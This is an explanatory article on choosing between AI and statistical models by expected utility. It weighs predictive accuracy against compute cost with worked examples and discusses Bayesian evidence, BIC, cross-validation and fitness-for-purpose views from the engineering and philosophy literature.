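# Choosing between AI models by expected utility: accuracy, compute cost and safety

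## Model choice as a decision under uncertainty

Model choice means picking one of several models that could do the same job. The model may be an equation that predicts house prices from a few measurements, an engineer's simulation of a bridge, or an AI system that drafts contracts. Better models usually cost more money or take more time, so the user must decide how much money or time the extra accuracy is worth before knowing how each model will perform on the case in hand. In Bayesian decision theory, a branch of statistics, the rule for such decisions is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

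Statisticians and engineers worked out the rule for their own models, and users of AI now face the same question. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Running it takes computer time, which suppliers charge for by the token, with a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. Reasoning models also write out intermediate work before they answer, and an "effort" setting controls how much of this work and checking they do.

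OpenAI's October 2026 rate card for business customers listed GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra was a hundred times as expensive, at $10 and $50. A request with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost 0.3 cents on Luna and 30 cents on Astra. If higher effort increased the output to 10,000 tokens, the Astra request would cost 70 cents at the same price per token.

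OpenAI and Anthropic do not recommend their strongest models for every job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) offers Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, suggests that most users start with Claude Opus 5.5 instead. Anthropic's *Effort* says that Fable 5.2 runs slower and costs more at the top effort level, "max", than one level down, often for only a small gain. This sensible advice leaves the user to judge which jobs are hard and what a small gain is worth, both of which are inputs to the expected-utility rule.

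### The rule and its parts

Kamariotis and Chatzi (2023), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic model selection for monitored systems*, state the rule for engineers who have several simulations of one structure to choose from, and try it on two models of a small vibrating system. In their notation, slightly simplified, the engineer should

choose the action a that maximises E[U(a, θ) | data].

Here a is an action of the form "use model i", so ten candidate models give ten actions. A model with several effort settings gives one action per setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page, for example, lists five levels, so that model gives five actions. θ (theta) is the state of the world, meaning whatever affects the result and is unknown to the decider, such as the stiffness of a beam or the difficulty of a document. U(a, θ) is the utility, a number for how good the result of action a would be in state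 θ. E[… | data] is the average utility over all possible states, weighted by the probability of each state given the data.

To get those probabilities, the decider first assigns each state a prior probability, based on experience or general knowledge, before looking at the data. The decider then uses Bayes' theorem to update the priors, multiplying each one by the probability of seeing the data if that state were the true one and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. These updated probabilities, called the posterior, are the weights in the average.

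With two or three states, the sum is easy to do on paper. When θ has dozens of components, as it often does in real problems, the usual method is to have a computer draw thousands of values of θ from the posterior, calculate an action's utility for each draw, and take the plain average. Gimenez, Keller and Milleret (2026) point out in *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* that this is little extra work for a statistician who already has the posterior. They complain that most analyses in their own field, ecology, stop at the posterior and give no guidance to the people who must act.

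### Two models, two kinds of file

Suppose an insurer wants a language model to pull the figures out of a claim file. (The numbers here are invented.) Correct figures are worth $10 to the insurer and wrong ones are worth nothing. A cheap model costs $1 per file and a strong model $4. The file may be plain or tangled, and nobody can tell which without reading it through. The cheap model gets plain files right and tangled files wrong, while the strong model gets both right. Subtracting the cost from the value of the result gives the four utilities, in dollars:

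| State of the world | Use the cheap model | Use the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Tangled file | 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

In the insurer's experience one file in five is tangled, so the prior probabilities are 0.8 for plain and 0.2 for tangled. The expected utilities are then

- cheap model: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.0
- strong model: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.0

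and the insurer should use the cheap model, knowing full well that the strong one is more accurate.

Now a clerk notices handwriting in the margins of this particular file. Past records show handwriting in 80% of tangled files and in 30% of plain ones. Bayes' theorem gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for tangled and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for plain, and after rescaling the posterior probability that the file is tangled is 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4. The sums become

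- cheap model: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5.0
- strong model: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.0

and the choice flips. Prices and models are as they were; one probability has moved from 0.2 to 0.4. The turning point lies at 0.3. If p is the probability of a tangled file, the strong model brings in an extra 10p dollars on average and costs an extra $3, so it pays for itself when 10p is greater than 3.

The choice of model depends heavily on the $10 in that inequality, which is this insurer's price of error, the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake. If wrong figures also led the insurer to overpay the claim by $20, the gap between a right and a wrong result would be $30, the turning point would fall to 0.1, and the strong model would have been the better choice from the start.

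### Reward minus cost

The table above mixes two things that are easier to handle apart. One is the predictive reward, the part of utility that accurate output earns before anyone subtracts a cost. The other is the cost itself. Written out,

U = predictive reward − λ × cost.

The factor λ (lambda) converts cost into units of reward. In the example, reward and cost were both in dollars, so λ was 1. More often they are in different units. Tests of AI models measure the share of tasks a model gets right, while cost is in dollars or minutes of waiting, so someone has to decide how many correct answers a dollar or a minute is worth.

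Before the clerk sees the handwriting, the insurer's expected reward is 0.8 for the cheap model and 1.0 for the strong one, counting a correct result as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the insurer values a correct result at $10, its λ is 0.1 per dollar, and it should buy the cheap model, which gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 against 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the strong one. A second insurer has larger claims and values a correct result at $50. Its λ is 0.02 per dollar, the totals are 0.78 and 0.92, and it should buy the strong model. The two firms agree about how often files are tangled, how well each model reads them and what each model costs. They differ only in how much they value a correct result, but this leads them to choose different models whenever the probability of a tangled file is between 0.06 and 0.3. Further evidence, such as the clerk's handwriting clue, does not determine what a correct result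 is worth to either firm, but it can bring their choices together by moving the probability out of that range.

This is why λ has to come from the person deciding. A firm can support its figure with facts, such as the staff time that a correct extraction saves, but the firm must still decide which facts count and how much. Gimenez and colleagues make the same division explicit in a study of wolves in France, where the authorities decide each year how many animals people may shoot. Their utility is the net benefit of each wolf removed, minus a weight α times the probability that the population falls below a safe minimum. The statistician supplies the probability, but α and the safe minimum express the managers' preferences, which cannot be derived from ecological data. Karhunen (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Model Choice*, compared nine methods for selecting the variables in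 a regression and found that the right one depends on the researcher's payoffs. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false positives should use a cautious method or report nothing, which is poor advice for someone who mainly wants to avoid missing a real effect.

A constant λ gives every extra dollar or minute the same weight. That assumption fails near a fixed budget or a deadline, where one more minute can make the answer useless, so the decider needs the whole distribution of possible prices and completion times, not just the averages. The cost of a language model also depends on θ, because a hard task uses more tokens than an easy one. In a tutorial on the effort setting, Anthropic argues that a strong model often costs less per finished task than a weak one despite its higher price per token, since it can finish in one pass what the weak model needs several rounds of correction to get right.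 Anthropic sells both kinds of model and supports the claim with an illustration, not measurements, so a buyer has reason to check it on their own work. If it holds for a given job, the strong model offers both a higher reward and a lower cost, and the choice no longer depends on λ.

### Where the rule comes from

The use of expected utility on practical problems of this sort is more recent than the idea itself, and owes much to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer at Harvard Business School. Their *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, set out to develop techniques by which the theory "can actually be applied to the economic analysis of typical sampling problems". Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, records Raiffa's account of the book's origins. Schlaifer had trained as a classical historian, and the school asked him to teach statistics when its only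 professor of the subject retired. He read the standard authors, concluded that they did not address a businessman's main problem, how to act under uncertainty, and worked out a Bayesian theory of decision. Raiffa had reached the same approach through game theory. A typical problem was how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown.

The book lays out a decision as a tree with four moves. First, the decider chooses an experiment or goes without one. Chance then determines the result, the decider acts, and chance reveals the true state. The insurer's clerk got the handwriting clue for free, but information usually takes money or effort to get, so the decider's first move is to weigh whether it is worth getting. Running one's own tasks at several effort levels before settling on one, as Anthropic advises, is an experiment of this kind.

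In 1968, the British statistician Dennis Lindley included the cost of using a model in the choice of model. He considered multiple regression, which predicts one quantity from several others, and assumed that each of those others costs something to observe. *Economic variable selection* (Miyawaki and MacEachern, 2019), which builds on his paper, gives examples of such costs: the fee for a customer's credit history, the wait for a laboratory result, and the computing time needed for an awkward variable. Miyawaki and MacEachern choose the set of variables x that minimises L(x) + c(x), where L is the expected squared error of the prediction and c is the cost of the set, expressed in the same units as the error. This is equivalent to maximising reward minus cost, with −L as the reward. A model that is slightly worse by the usual statistical standards can therefore be the better choice if its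 variables cost less to observe.

In *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Simplification of Models*, Kadane and Dickey (1980) imagine a forecaster who can either measure x and predict y from it, or skip the measurement and predict the same value of y every time. Measuring x adds a loss of c. If the forecaster doesn't measure x, the expected squared error is the variance of y. Measuring x removes the part of that variance which x explains, so x is worth measuring only if that part is greater than c, even when x and y are certainly related.

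Kadane and Dickey most wanted to make that last point. The standard tests of their day checked whether a simpler model was true. Economists already know that nearly all their models are false, and with enough data such a test will almost always reject the simpler one, so the result depends more on the sample size than on how wrong the model is. Kadane and Dickey proposed asking instead, "Is it useful to assume that…?" This explains why a scientist with the same data and beliefs may use a simple model for one purpose and an elaborate one for another, since the utility function changes with the purpose.

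They also showed that when the extra variable is free, having it can never lower the best expected reward, because a forecaster can always ignore it. Preferring the smaller model therefore requires the extra variable to have some positive cost. Likewise, if the strong model does at least as well on every kind of file, and the insurer's utility includes only predictive reward and the cost of running the model, that cost is the only possible reason for rejecting the strong model.

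## What fidelity means, and why it depends on the question

Kadane and Dickey's result holds when a forecaster can ignore whatever the larger model adds. Engineers often choose between models where the simpler one is not a special case of the more detailed one. A detailed simulation may be unable to use a measurement that a rough one uses, or it may depend on a dozen quantities that nobody has measured. It can then predict worse than the rough one, and an engineer following the expected-utility rule would choose the rough one even if computing were free.

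### Detail, accuracy and cost

Engineers call a detailed simulation "high-fidelity". *Review of Multi-fidelity Models* (2023), a survey of more than 150 papers, defines fidelity as a model's level of detail and accuracy. It adds that higher fidelity is usually assumed to give better results and need more computing. Engineers can lower fidelity by leaving out some of the physics, working in two dimensions instead of three, using a coarser grid, or stopping the calculation before it converges.

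Whether a model counts as high or low fidelity depends on what it is compared with. A three-dimensional simulation takes more resources than a formula but fewer than a real experiment. Sometimes there is no clear ranking, as between a one-dimensional model with a fine grid and a three-dimensional model with a coarse one.

It is clearer to define fidelity as how closely a model reproduces the system it represents, for a stated quantity, and to treat detail as one way of achieving it. A definition that combines detail and accuracy hides the cases where a model has one without the other. Every added part brings parameters (numbers such as a stiffness or a rate of friction) that someone must set from data. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022), which surveys simulations that engineers keep in step with a physical object, warns that a high-fidelity model can be inaccurate if its users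 lack the data to tune it. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) points out that a model that needs little computation may omit behaviour that matters to the decision. For example, a bridge model that leaves out wind may predict the effect of lorries' weight well enough but be useless for predicting how the bridge behaves in a gale.

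Accuracy also differs from precision. An accurate prediction is close to the true value, while a precise one has a narrow range. A thermometer that always reads between 24.9 and 25.1 degrees in a room at 20 degrees is precise but inaccurate.

### Fitness for purpose

In *Modeling*, the philosopher Weisberg (2016) divides modellers' standards of fidelity into two groups. Dynamical fidelity criteria set how close a model's output must be to the real system's output. Representational fidelity criteria set how well the model's inner workings must match the causes at work in the real system.

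A model can match its target closely enough for one purpose but not for another. Weisberg's example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Households from two groups live on a grid of 51 by 51 squares, and a household moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group. Households usually end up with about 70% of their neighbours from their own group. A researcher who wanted to forecast segregation in Philadelphia's districts would need the model to match closely both the pattern and people's reasons for moving. Someone who only wants to show how mild preferences could produce a divided city needs a rough match to the pattern, and need not believe that real families follow the model's rule.

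In *Validating Idealized Models*, Weisberg compares two simulations of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe. The older one is a flat grid whose cells pass through four stages, from open ground to mature beech. The newer one, called BEFORE, adds four layers of height, the crowns of trees, and storms. Both produce a patchwork of trees at different stages, but only BEFORE can be used to study how long a forest takes to recover from an extreme storm (about 100 years in the simulation). Even so, Weisberg thinks it misleading to call BEFORE more accurate. Both models are far from the truth, and the older one does not misrepresent the height of trees, since it does not represent height at all. Weisberg would instead score a model from 0 to 1 by weighing the features it shares with its target against those that only one of them has, where the scientist's purpose determines the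 weights.

*Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2024) lists several ways to think about a model's quality, including accurate and comprehensive representation, relevant similarity, and fitness for purpose. Parker, a philosopher, is known for defending an "adequacy-for-purpose" view, on which a model is adequate if its users, with their own method and in their own circumstances, are very likely to achieve their aim with it. This depends only partly on how closely the model resembles the system. A model that closely resembles real storm surges is still inadequate for a forecaster if it takes three days to predict tomorrow's flood, or if it magnifies common errors in its input readings.

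*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models from the CMIP6 generation less weight or none when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. The US Defense Department's rules also define validation as measuring a model's accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model", according to STAT COE (2022), a military centre for test methods.

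Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that such views can give poor guidance when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. Wallis's example comes from research on microbes, but the problem is general, because a producer may not know which purposes to test for. This problem affects the expected-utility rule less, because the user who applies it knows the purpose.

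### One test rig, two models

Kamariotis and Chatzi quantify a choice of this kind for a test rig in which a mass of just under a kilogram sits on a spring inside a frame about ten times as heavy. An experimenter hits the frame with a hammer, and sensors record the force of the blow and the accelerations of the frame and the mass. Kumar and Platz (2025), who studied the damping forces in the same rig, explain that it represents a car's suspension, with the mass as a quarter of the car and the shaking frame as an uneven road.

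The simple model is a single mass on a spring whose base moves. Its three uncertain parameters are the mass, the stiffness of the spring, and the damping, which controls how fast the vibration dies away. The detailed model adds the frame as a second mass with its own stiffness and damping, bringing the total to six parameters. It starts from the hammer blow instead of the movement of the base.

The quantity of interest, meaning the particular output that the user wants to predict, was how strongly the mass vibrates at each frequency from 0 to 100 hertz (cycles per second). Kamariotis and Chatzi first gave every parameter a prior. For the stiffness of the spring, for example, they used a bell curve centred on 38,494 newtons per metre with a standard deviation of 6.6%. They then updated the priors on the recorded vibration and drew 1,000 sets of parameter values from each model's posterior.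 Each set gives a predicted curve, which they compared with the measured one:

error = √( Σ (predicted − measured)² / Σ measured² ),

where the sums run over the frequencies. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and a model that predicted no vibration at all would have an error of 1.

Finally, they converted each error into a utility and averaged the utilities over the 1,000 draws. The simple model had an expected utility of 0.852 and the detailed one 0.684, so the simple model is the better choice under the rule.

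The utility function describes a risk-neutral user, so it is a straight line: each equal rise in error lowers utility by the same amount. The ranking of the models therefore depends only on their average error, however steep the line is. A user who especially fears large errors would need a curved function, and could in principle rank the two models differently.

Kamariotis and Chatzi then changed the question. Suppose the engineer has only a record of the mass's acceleration and wants to describe the frequencies at which the whole system vibrates. The record has two peaks, one from the frame and one from the mass. Kumar and Platz put the frame's natural frequency at about 1 hertz and the mass's at 26 to 37 hertz, depending on the settings. A single mass on a spring has only one resonant peak, so Kamariotis and Chatzi prefer the detailed model for a task that needs both.

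### Weak points in the comparison

Kamariotis and Chatzi set out to balance accuracy against compute cost, but they never calculated the cost. They reasonably assumed that the simple model has the lower compute cost, so including it could only increase that model's lead. To win, the detailed model would have needed a cost advantage of more than 0.168 units of utility. This is enough to choose the simple model, but it leaves the trade-off between reward and cost untested. The costs were probably tiny anyway. Bandy, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating and Quantifying Uncertainties in the Vibration Isolation Round-Robin Challenge*, calibrated a two-mass model of the same rig in under ten minutes on one processor core.

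More seriously, the two models started from different measurements. The simple model needs the movement of the frame as its input, and Kamariotis and Chatzi supplied the recorded movement, which already contains the frame's peak. They acknowledge that this is the only reason the simple model's predictions show two peaks. The detailed model had to calculate the frame's movement from the hammer blow, and any error there carried over to its prediction for the mass. The scores of 0.852 and 0.684 therefore each apply to a combination of model and sensor. An engineer with no sensor on the frame cannot use the winning combination, and one who has to buy the sensor should add its price to the cost of the simple model, as Lindley did with the variables in a regression. The detailed model is larger, but its loss does not contradict Kadane and Dickey, because it did not use the frame's recorded movement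 and so did not contain everything the simple model had.

Kamariotis and Chatzi also scored the models on the same vibration record they had used to calibrate them. This usually favors the model with more parameters, a bias statisticians have ways to correct, so it is unlikely to explain the simple model's win. But 0.852 measures how well the simple model reproduces a blow already on record, and it may predict the next one less well.

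In a harder test of their two-mass model, Bandy and colleagues calibrated it with a mass of 0.92 kilograms in the rig, then used it without recalibration to predict the resonant frequency and peak height for a lighter mass (0.79 kilograms) and a heavier one (1.06 kilograms). They tried three descriptions of the measurement noise and found the model accurate with two of them. With the third, which assumed very little noise, the predicted range for the peak height was so narrow that the measured value fell outside it, even for the mass used in calibration. They did not pursue that version, which was precise but not accurate.

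Bandy and colleagues also report that all of these models would fail if the quantity of interest were the acceleration of the mass over the first half-second. This is better evidence that the question matters than Kamariotis and Chatzi's second comparison, because Bandy and colleagues kept the model and the data fixed and changed only the quantity of interest. Kamariotis and Chatzi calculated no utilities for their second comparison, and when they changed the question, they also removed the records of the frame and the hammer. The simple model had reproduced both peaks when it had the frame's record, so the reversal may be due as much to the missing sensor as to the new question.

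### Selecting for the quantity of interest

Often nobody can measure the quantity of interest before the decision. Terejanu, Oliver and Simmons (2011), in *Application of Predictive Model Selection to Coupled Models*, give the example of whether a space shuttle's heat shield will fail on re-entry. The conventional Bayesian method is to pick the model with the highest posterior probability, which depends on how well the model accounts for the available data. Those data may have little bearing on whether the shield will fail, so Terejanu and colleagues take the quantity of interest into account when choosing a model.

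Their method begins with the forecast that each model makes for the quantity q, in the form of a probability distribution p_j(q). The next step is to combine the forecasts into one, p(q), by averaging them with the models' posterior probabilities as weights. The combined forecast takes account of the uncertainty about which model is right. If the user can keep only one model, the best is the one whose own forecast lies closest to the combined forecast. Terejanu and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

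KL(p ‖ p_j) = Σ p(q) × ln( p(q) / p_j(q) ),

which is zero when the two forecasts agree and becomes large when p_j gives very little probability to something that is fairly likely under p. They derive this from expected utility. The utility of a model is minus the divergence between the true distribution of q and the model's forecast, and since nobody knows the true distribution, they average over all the candidates. After some algebra, the model with the highest expected utility turns out to be the one with the smallest KL(p ‖ p_j).

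An invented example shows how this can overrule the more probable model. Two models forecast whether a machine will exceed its safe speed. Model A has a posterior probability of 0.56 and puts the chance at 2%. Model B has a posterior probability of 0.44 and puts it at 40%. The combined forecast is 0.56 × 0.02 + 0.44 × 0.40 = 0.187, and the divergences are

- model A: 0.187 × ln(0.187 / 0.02) + 0.813 × ln(0.813 / 0.98) = 0.27
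- model B: 0.187 × ln(0.187 / 0.40) + 0.813 × ln(0.813 / 0.60) = 0.10

Model B is the better single choice, because model A all but rules out something that has nearly a one-in-five chance of happening.

Terejanu and colleagues tried the method on a simulated weight on a spring, pushed by a force that fades with time. They had three models of the spring and three of the force, giving nine combinations, and generated the data from one of them. The quantity of interest was the weight's highest speed. In the first test, all nine combinations were available, and there were enough data to give the true one a posterior probability of 1.00 after rounding. The conventional method and the new one both chose it. When the data are this clear, an engineer can pick the best spring model and the best force model separately, without running the other combinations.

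The second test left out the true force model and used only seven measurements of the force. The two remaining models were a plain exponential decay with two parameters and a linear decay with an added oscillation, which has four. The four-parameter model was slightly more probable, at 0.56 against 0.44, and the conventional method chose it, but that model's forecast missed the true highest speed altogether. The new method chose the exponential decay, which had the lower divergence, at 0.62 against 1.64. The true highest speed lay within that model's forecast, though only in the tail.

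This utility had no term for compute, so the two-parameter model ranked first on predictive reward alone. The four-parameter model could not reproduce it, because switching off the oscillation leaves a straight-line decay, not an exponential one. The result holds for the highest speed, given those seven measurements, and the same calculation for another quantity could favour the four-parameter model. The ranking of models therefore depends on the user's question, and a simpler model can rank first even when compute is ignored.

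The user must run every combination to build the combined forecast, so the method makes most sense when the chosen model will then be used many times. The combined forecast is also only as good as the candidates in it. In a third test, Terejanu and colleagues removed the true spring model as well as the true force model. Both methods then picked the same combination. Every remaining forecast, including the combined one, gave the true speed a very low probability, and the researchers' only remedy was to think of more models.

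## Two reasons to prefer a simpler model

Someone may prefer the smaller of two models for a statistical reason or an economic one. The statistical reason is that a flexible model can fit the noise in its data, so a close fit is weaker evidence that it will predict well than it would be for a simpler model. Statisticians correct for this by deducting a complexity penalty from the model's score. The economic reason is that larger models usually cost more to run.

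The complexity penalty and the compute cost are easy to confuse because both tend to grow with the size of the model. The complexity penalty is part of estimating how accurate a model will be, so it would be just as large if computing were free. The compute cost would apply even if everyone knew the model's accuracy exactly.

### The evidence for a flexible model

Bayesian statisticians measure how well data support a model by its marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, define it as the probability that the model would generate the data if someone drew its parameters at random from their prior. For a model with a finite list of settings,

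evidence = Σ (prior probability of the setting) × (probability of the data under that setting).

Suppose model A has no adjustable parameters and gives the data a probability of 0.1. Model B has one parameter with 100 possible settings, all equally likely before anyone sees the data. Five of the settings give the data a probability of 0.8 and the rest give it almost none. The evidence for B is 5 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the data favour A by 2.5 to 1, even though B's best settings give the data eight times the probability that A does and the calculation includes no penalty for compute. A is favoured because 95% of B's prior probability was on settings that give the data almost no probability.

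Knuth, Habeck and colleagues write the evidence as the best fit multiplied by an "Occam factor", named after the maxim that one should not multiply entities without necessity (*Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection*, 2014). B's best fit is 0.8 and its Occam factor is 0.05, so its evidence is 0.04. A has no dial, so its Occam factor is 1. The factors of independent dials multiply, so a model with three dials like B's would have an Occam factor of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. It would have to fit 8,000 times better than a model with no dials to have the same evidence.

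Lotfi and colleagues show why this makes sense with the example of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory could not fully explain. An undiscovered planet or a belt of debris could have accounted for many different orbits, while general relativity allowed almost no orbit other than the one astronomers saw. The observed orbit is therefore stronger evidence for relativity than for a planet or debris.

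The size of the penalty depends on the prior, though, not on the number of settings. If the statistician had good reason to put half the prior probability on B's five successful settings, B's evidence would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and B would be favoured four to one with the same dial. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives an example from a standard textbook, where the evidence favours a polynomial of middling order over a higher-order one. Wilson attributes this to the textbook's prior, which treats every coefficient alike. With a prior that made small higher-order coefficients more probable, the evidence could have favoured a polynomial of any order.

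### BIC and cross-validation

The evidence is often hard to calculate, because the sum runs over every possible combination of parameter values. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a shortcut for large samples. Poland and Shachter (1994), in *Three Approaches to Probability Model Selection*, give the general form as

score = ln(likelihood at the best-fitting parameters) − c × (number of parameters),

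where the likelihood is the probability of the data under those parameters. In BIC, c is half the natural logarithm of the number of observations. In the older Akaike information criterion, AIC, c is 1. With 1,000 observations, BIC deducts 3.45 for each parameter, so an extra parameter that raises the log-likelihood by 2 is worth having under AIC but not under BIC.

Cross-validation needs no explicit penalty for complexity. The analyst sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest, scores its predictions for the part set aside, and repeats this with other parts. A model that has fitted noise will predict the held-out data badly, so flexibility lowers the score only when it makes these predictions worse.

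The two approaches are more closely related than they look. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the logarithm of the evidence is a sum of cross-validation scores:

ln(evidence) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n).

Here S(p) is the average log score per observation over every way of leaving out p of the n observations. The last term leaves out all the data, so it scores predictions made from the prior alone. A tenth of the terms score predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. The evidence therefore includes a model's performance before it has learned much, which may not matter to someone who will use it only once it has learned more.

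Fong and Holmes show how a vague prior can make the evidence favor the wrong model. They simulated 100 observations scattered around a sloping line, then compared a flat line, a sloping line and a curve. Under a very vague prior for the slope, the log evidence was −158.8 for the flat line and −160.8 for the sloping one, so the evidence favored the flat line by a factor of about seven. When they instead fitted each model to half the data and scored it on the other half, the sloping line scored highest at −149.7, against −150.1 for the curve and −153.2 for the flat line.

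The same thing can happen to model B. Suppose a second batch of data arrives and A again gives it a probability of 0.1. If B's five good settings picked up a real pattern, B, with its dial now set, gives the new batch a probability of 0.8, eight times A's. If those settings only matched noise, they will probably predict the new batch badly. The evidence from the first batch favours A in either case. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the evidence is a sound way to compare hypotheses as they stood before the data, but an unreliable guide to which fitted model will predict best. Among the neural networks they trained, designs with higher evidence sometimes predicted worse.

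### Is the true model among the candidates?

Vehtari and Ojanen (2012) explain in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* that choosing the model with the highest posterior probability maximises expected utility if the user gets a utility of 1 for naming the true model and 0 for naming any other. With equal priors, this is the model with the highest evidence. Under this utility, naming a false model that predicts almost perfectly earns 0, the same as naming one that predicts badly.

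Such a goal makes sense only if one of the candidates is true. Vehtari and Ojanen call this the "M-closed" case, a term they borrow from the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. It rarely holds outside simulations such as Terejanu and colleagues' first test, in which they generated the data from one of their nine combinations. In the "M-completed" case, the true model is not on the list, but the analyst trusts one rich model to describe future data and can judge simpler candidates against its forecasts. In the "M-open" case, the analyst trusts no model to do this, so the observed data have to stand in for future data, and cross-validation is the natural method.

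With enough data, BIC will select the true model if it is among the candidates. AIC and cross-validation are better suited to prediction, which Vehtari and Ojanen consider more important for anyone maximising expected utility, but their comparisons are noisier when data are scarce. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for astrophysical model comparison using gravitational-wave background data* (2026) scores its models on only five observations and therefore advises caution about the result.

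A buyer of AI is in the M-open case, because nobody supposes that either of two language models is the true account of how claim files are written. The insurer wants correct figures from the next file, so it should base the predictive reward on a test of how accurately each model gets figures from new files.

### Charging for computation

Vehtari and Ojanen mention lower computing costs as a practical reason to accept a simpler model, along with cheaper data collection and easier explanation. They also observe that analysts who look for a simpler model with nearly the same performance usually leave that aim out of the utility function. Poland and Shachter bring the cost of computing into the formula, through what they call an effectiveness ratio:

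effectiveness = (likelihood of the data) / g(m),

where m is the size of the model and g(m) is the cost of computing with it. Their models approximate a complicated distribution by adding together m bell curves. More curves give a closer fit but make later calculations slower.

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into ln(likelihood) − ln g(m), which looks very much like BIC. Poland and Shachter's algebra shows that if each extra curve doubles the computation required, the ratio ranks the models exactly as a statistician would who believed beforehand that each extra curve made a model half as likely. The two calculations still mean different things, because a faster algorithm should reduce the penalty for computing but gives the statistician no reason to think large models more likely to be true. Poland and Shachter recommend their ratio partly because it also works when nobody believes any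 of the candidate models is true and the user has chosen them for convenience.

Provan (1993), in *Tradeoffs in Constructing and Evaluating Temporal Influence Diagrams*, faced the problem in medicine. A temporal influence diagram is a network of probabilities, decisions and payoffs that covers several periods of time. Provan's example helps a surgeon decide whether to operate on a patient with acute abdominal pain. Waiting may spare the patient a needless operation, but if the appendix perforates, the risk of death rises from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 42. Repeating the whole network for every period soon becomes too slow, so Provan looked for smaller versions and scored them by

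Υ = f + g,

where f is the predictive error, g is a penalty for the number of parameters, and a lower total is better. AIC and BIC are special cases.

Provan suggests that g could also serve as a measure of computing expense. That would make one number do two jobs, and nobody could then tell how much of it to remove when computers get faster. Provan's alternative is better: put a separate computation penalty, κ(θ), into the loss function to represent the resources needed to evaluate a model with parameters θ. Provan describes this only in words, but the simplest version would be

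total loss = L(θ, δ) + κ(θ),

where L is the loss from taking decision δ, such as operating. A small pilot study shows how much the statistical penalty can matter by itself. AIC picked a network in which each period depends on the one before. BIC picked one that follows only the observable signs of illness. With no penalty, a network that looks two periods back won narrowly. Provan gave only a summary of the pilot, and none of these scores included κ.

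### Ratio or difference

Poland and Shachter divide by the cost, whereas Provan's loss function and the expected-utility rule treat cost as something to add to losses or subtract from rewards. The choice can change the answer. Take the claim file with handwriting in the margins, for which the probability of a tangled file was 0.4:

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $6 | $10 |
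| Cost | $1 | $4 |
| Reward ÷ cost | 6 | 2.5 |
| Reward − cost | $5 | $6 |

For an insurer with one file to process, the right measure is benefit minus cost, since that is the money the insurer ends up with. The strong model does better on this measure, although the cheap model has the better ratio of benefit to cost.

The ratio of reward to cost is the right measure when the budget is fixed and there is more work than it can cover. If the insurer has $1,000 to spend and an unlimited supply of files like this one, the cheap model can process 1,000 of them for an expected reward of $6,000, while the strong model can process 250 for $2,500. But if there are only 250 files and no limit on spending, the strong model is better, with an expected $1,500 after costs compared with $1,250 for the cheap model.

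Ratios also rank models the same way after a general fall in prices, even when the best choice changes. For an ordinary file, with a 0.2 probability of being tangled, the expected rewards are $8 and $10, and both measures favour the cheap model at the original prices. If both prices fall by 90%, both ratios rise tenfold, to 80 and 25, and the cheap model stays as far ahead as before. The differences become $7.90 and $9.60, so the insurer should now buy the strong model. Poland and Shachter's ratio has a likelihood in the numerator instead of a sum of money, but a general price cut leaves its ranking unchanged for the same reason. A free model has an infinite ratio even if it is almost always wrong.

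### Counting a language model's size twice

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training sets. Other things equal, a model with more parameters does more arithmetic for every token and costs more to run. That cost lowers the model's expected utility, but its size alone doesn't show that it has overfitted, so it doesn't justify a further deduction.

That deduction is a mistake if the accuracy figure comes from fresh tasks. AIC and similar criteria start from a model's score on the data used to fit it, which is too high, and subtract an estimate of the excess. A score on new data has no such excess. Machine learning has long relied on scores of this second kind. Hardt (2025) explains in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that developers may do whatever they like with the training data because the ranking depends on a separate test set.

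Suppose a small model reads 80% of a fresh batch of claim files correctly at $1 per file, and a large one reads 90% correctly at $1.50 per file. If a correct result is worth $10, the small model is worth $8 − $1 = $7 per file and the large one $9 − $1.50 = $7.50. An insurer that subtracts another dollar per file from the large model's value for its complexity will choose the small one and give up 50 cents per file. Any overfitting by the large model has already lowered its accuracy on the fresh files, so a deduction for overfitting would count it twice.

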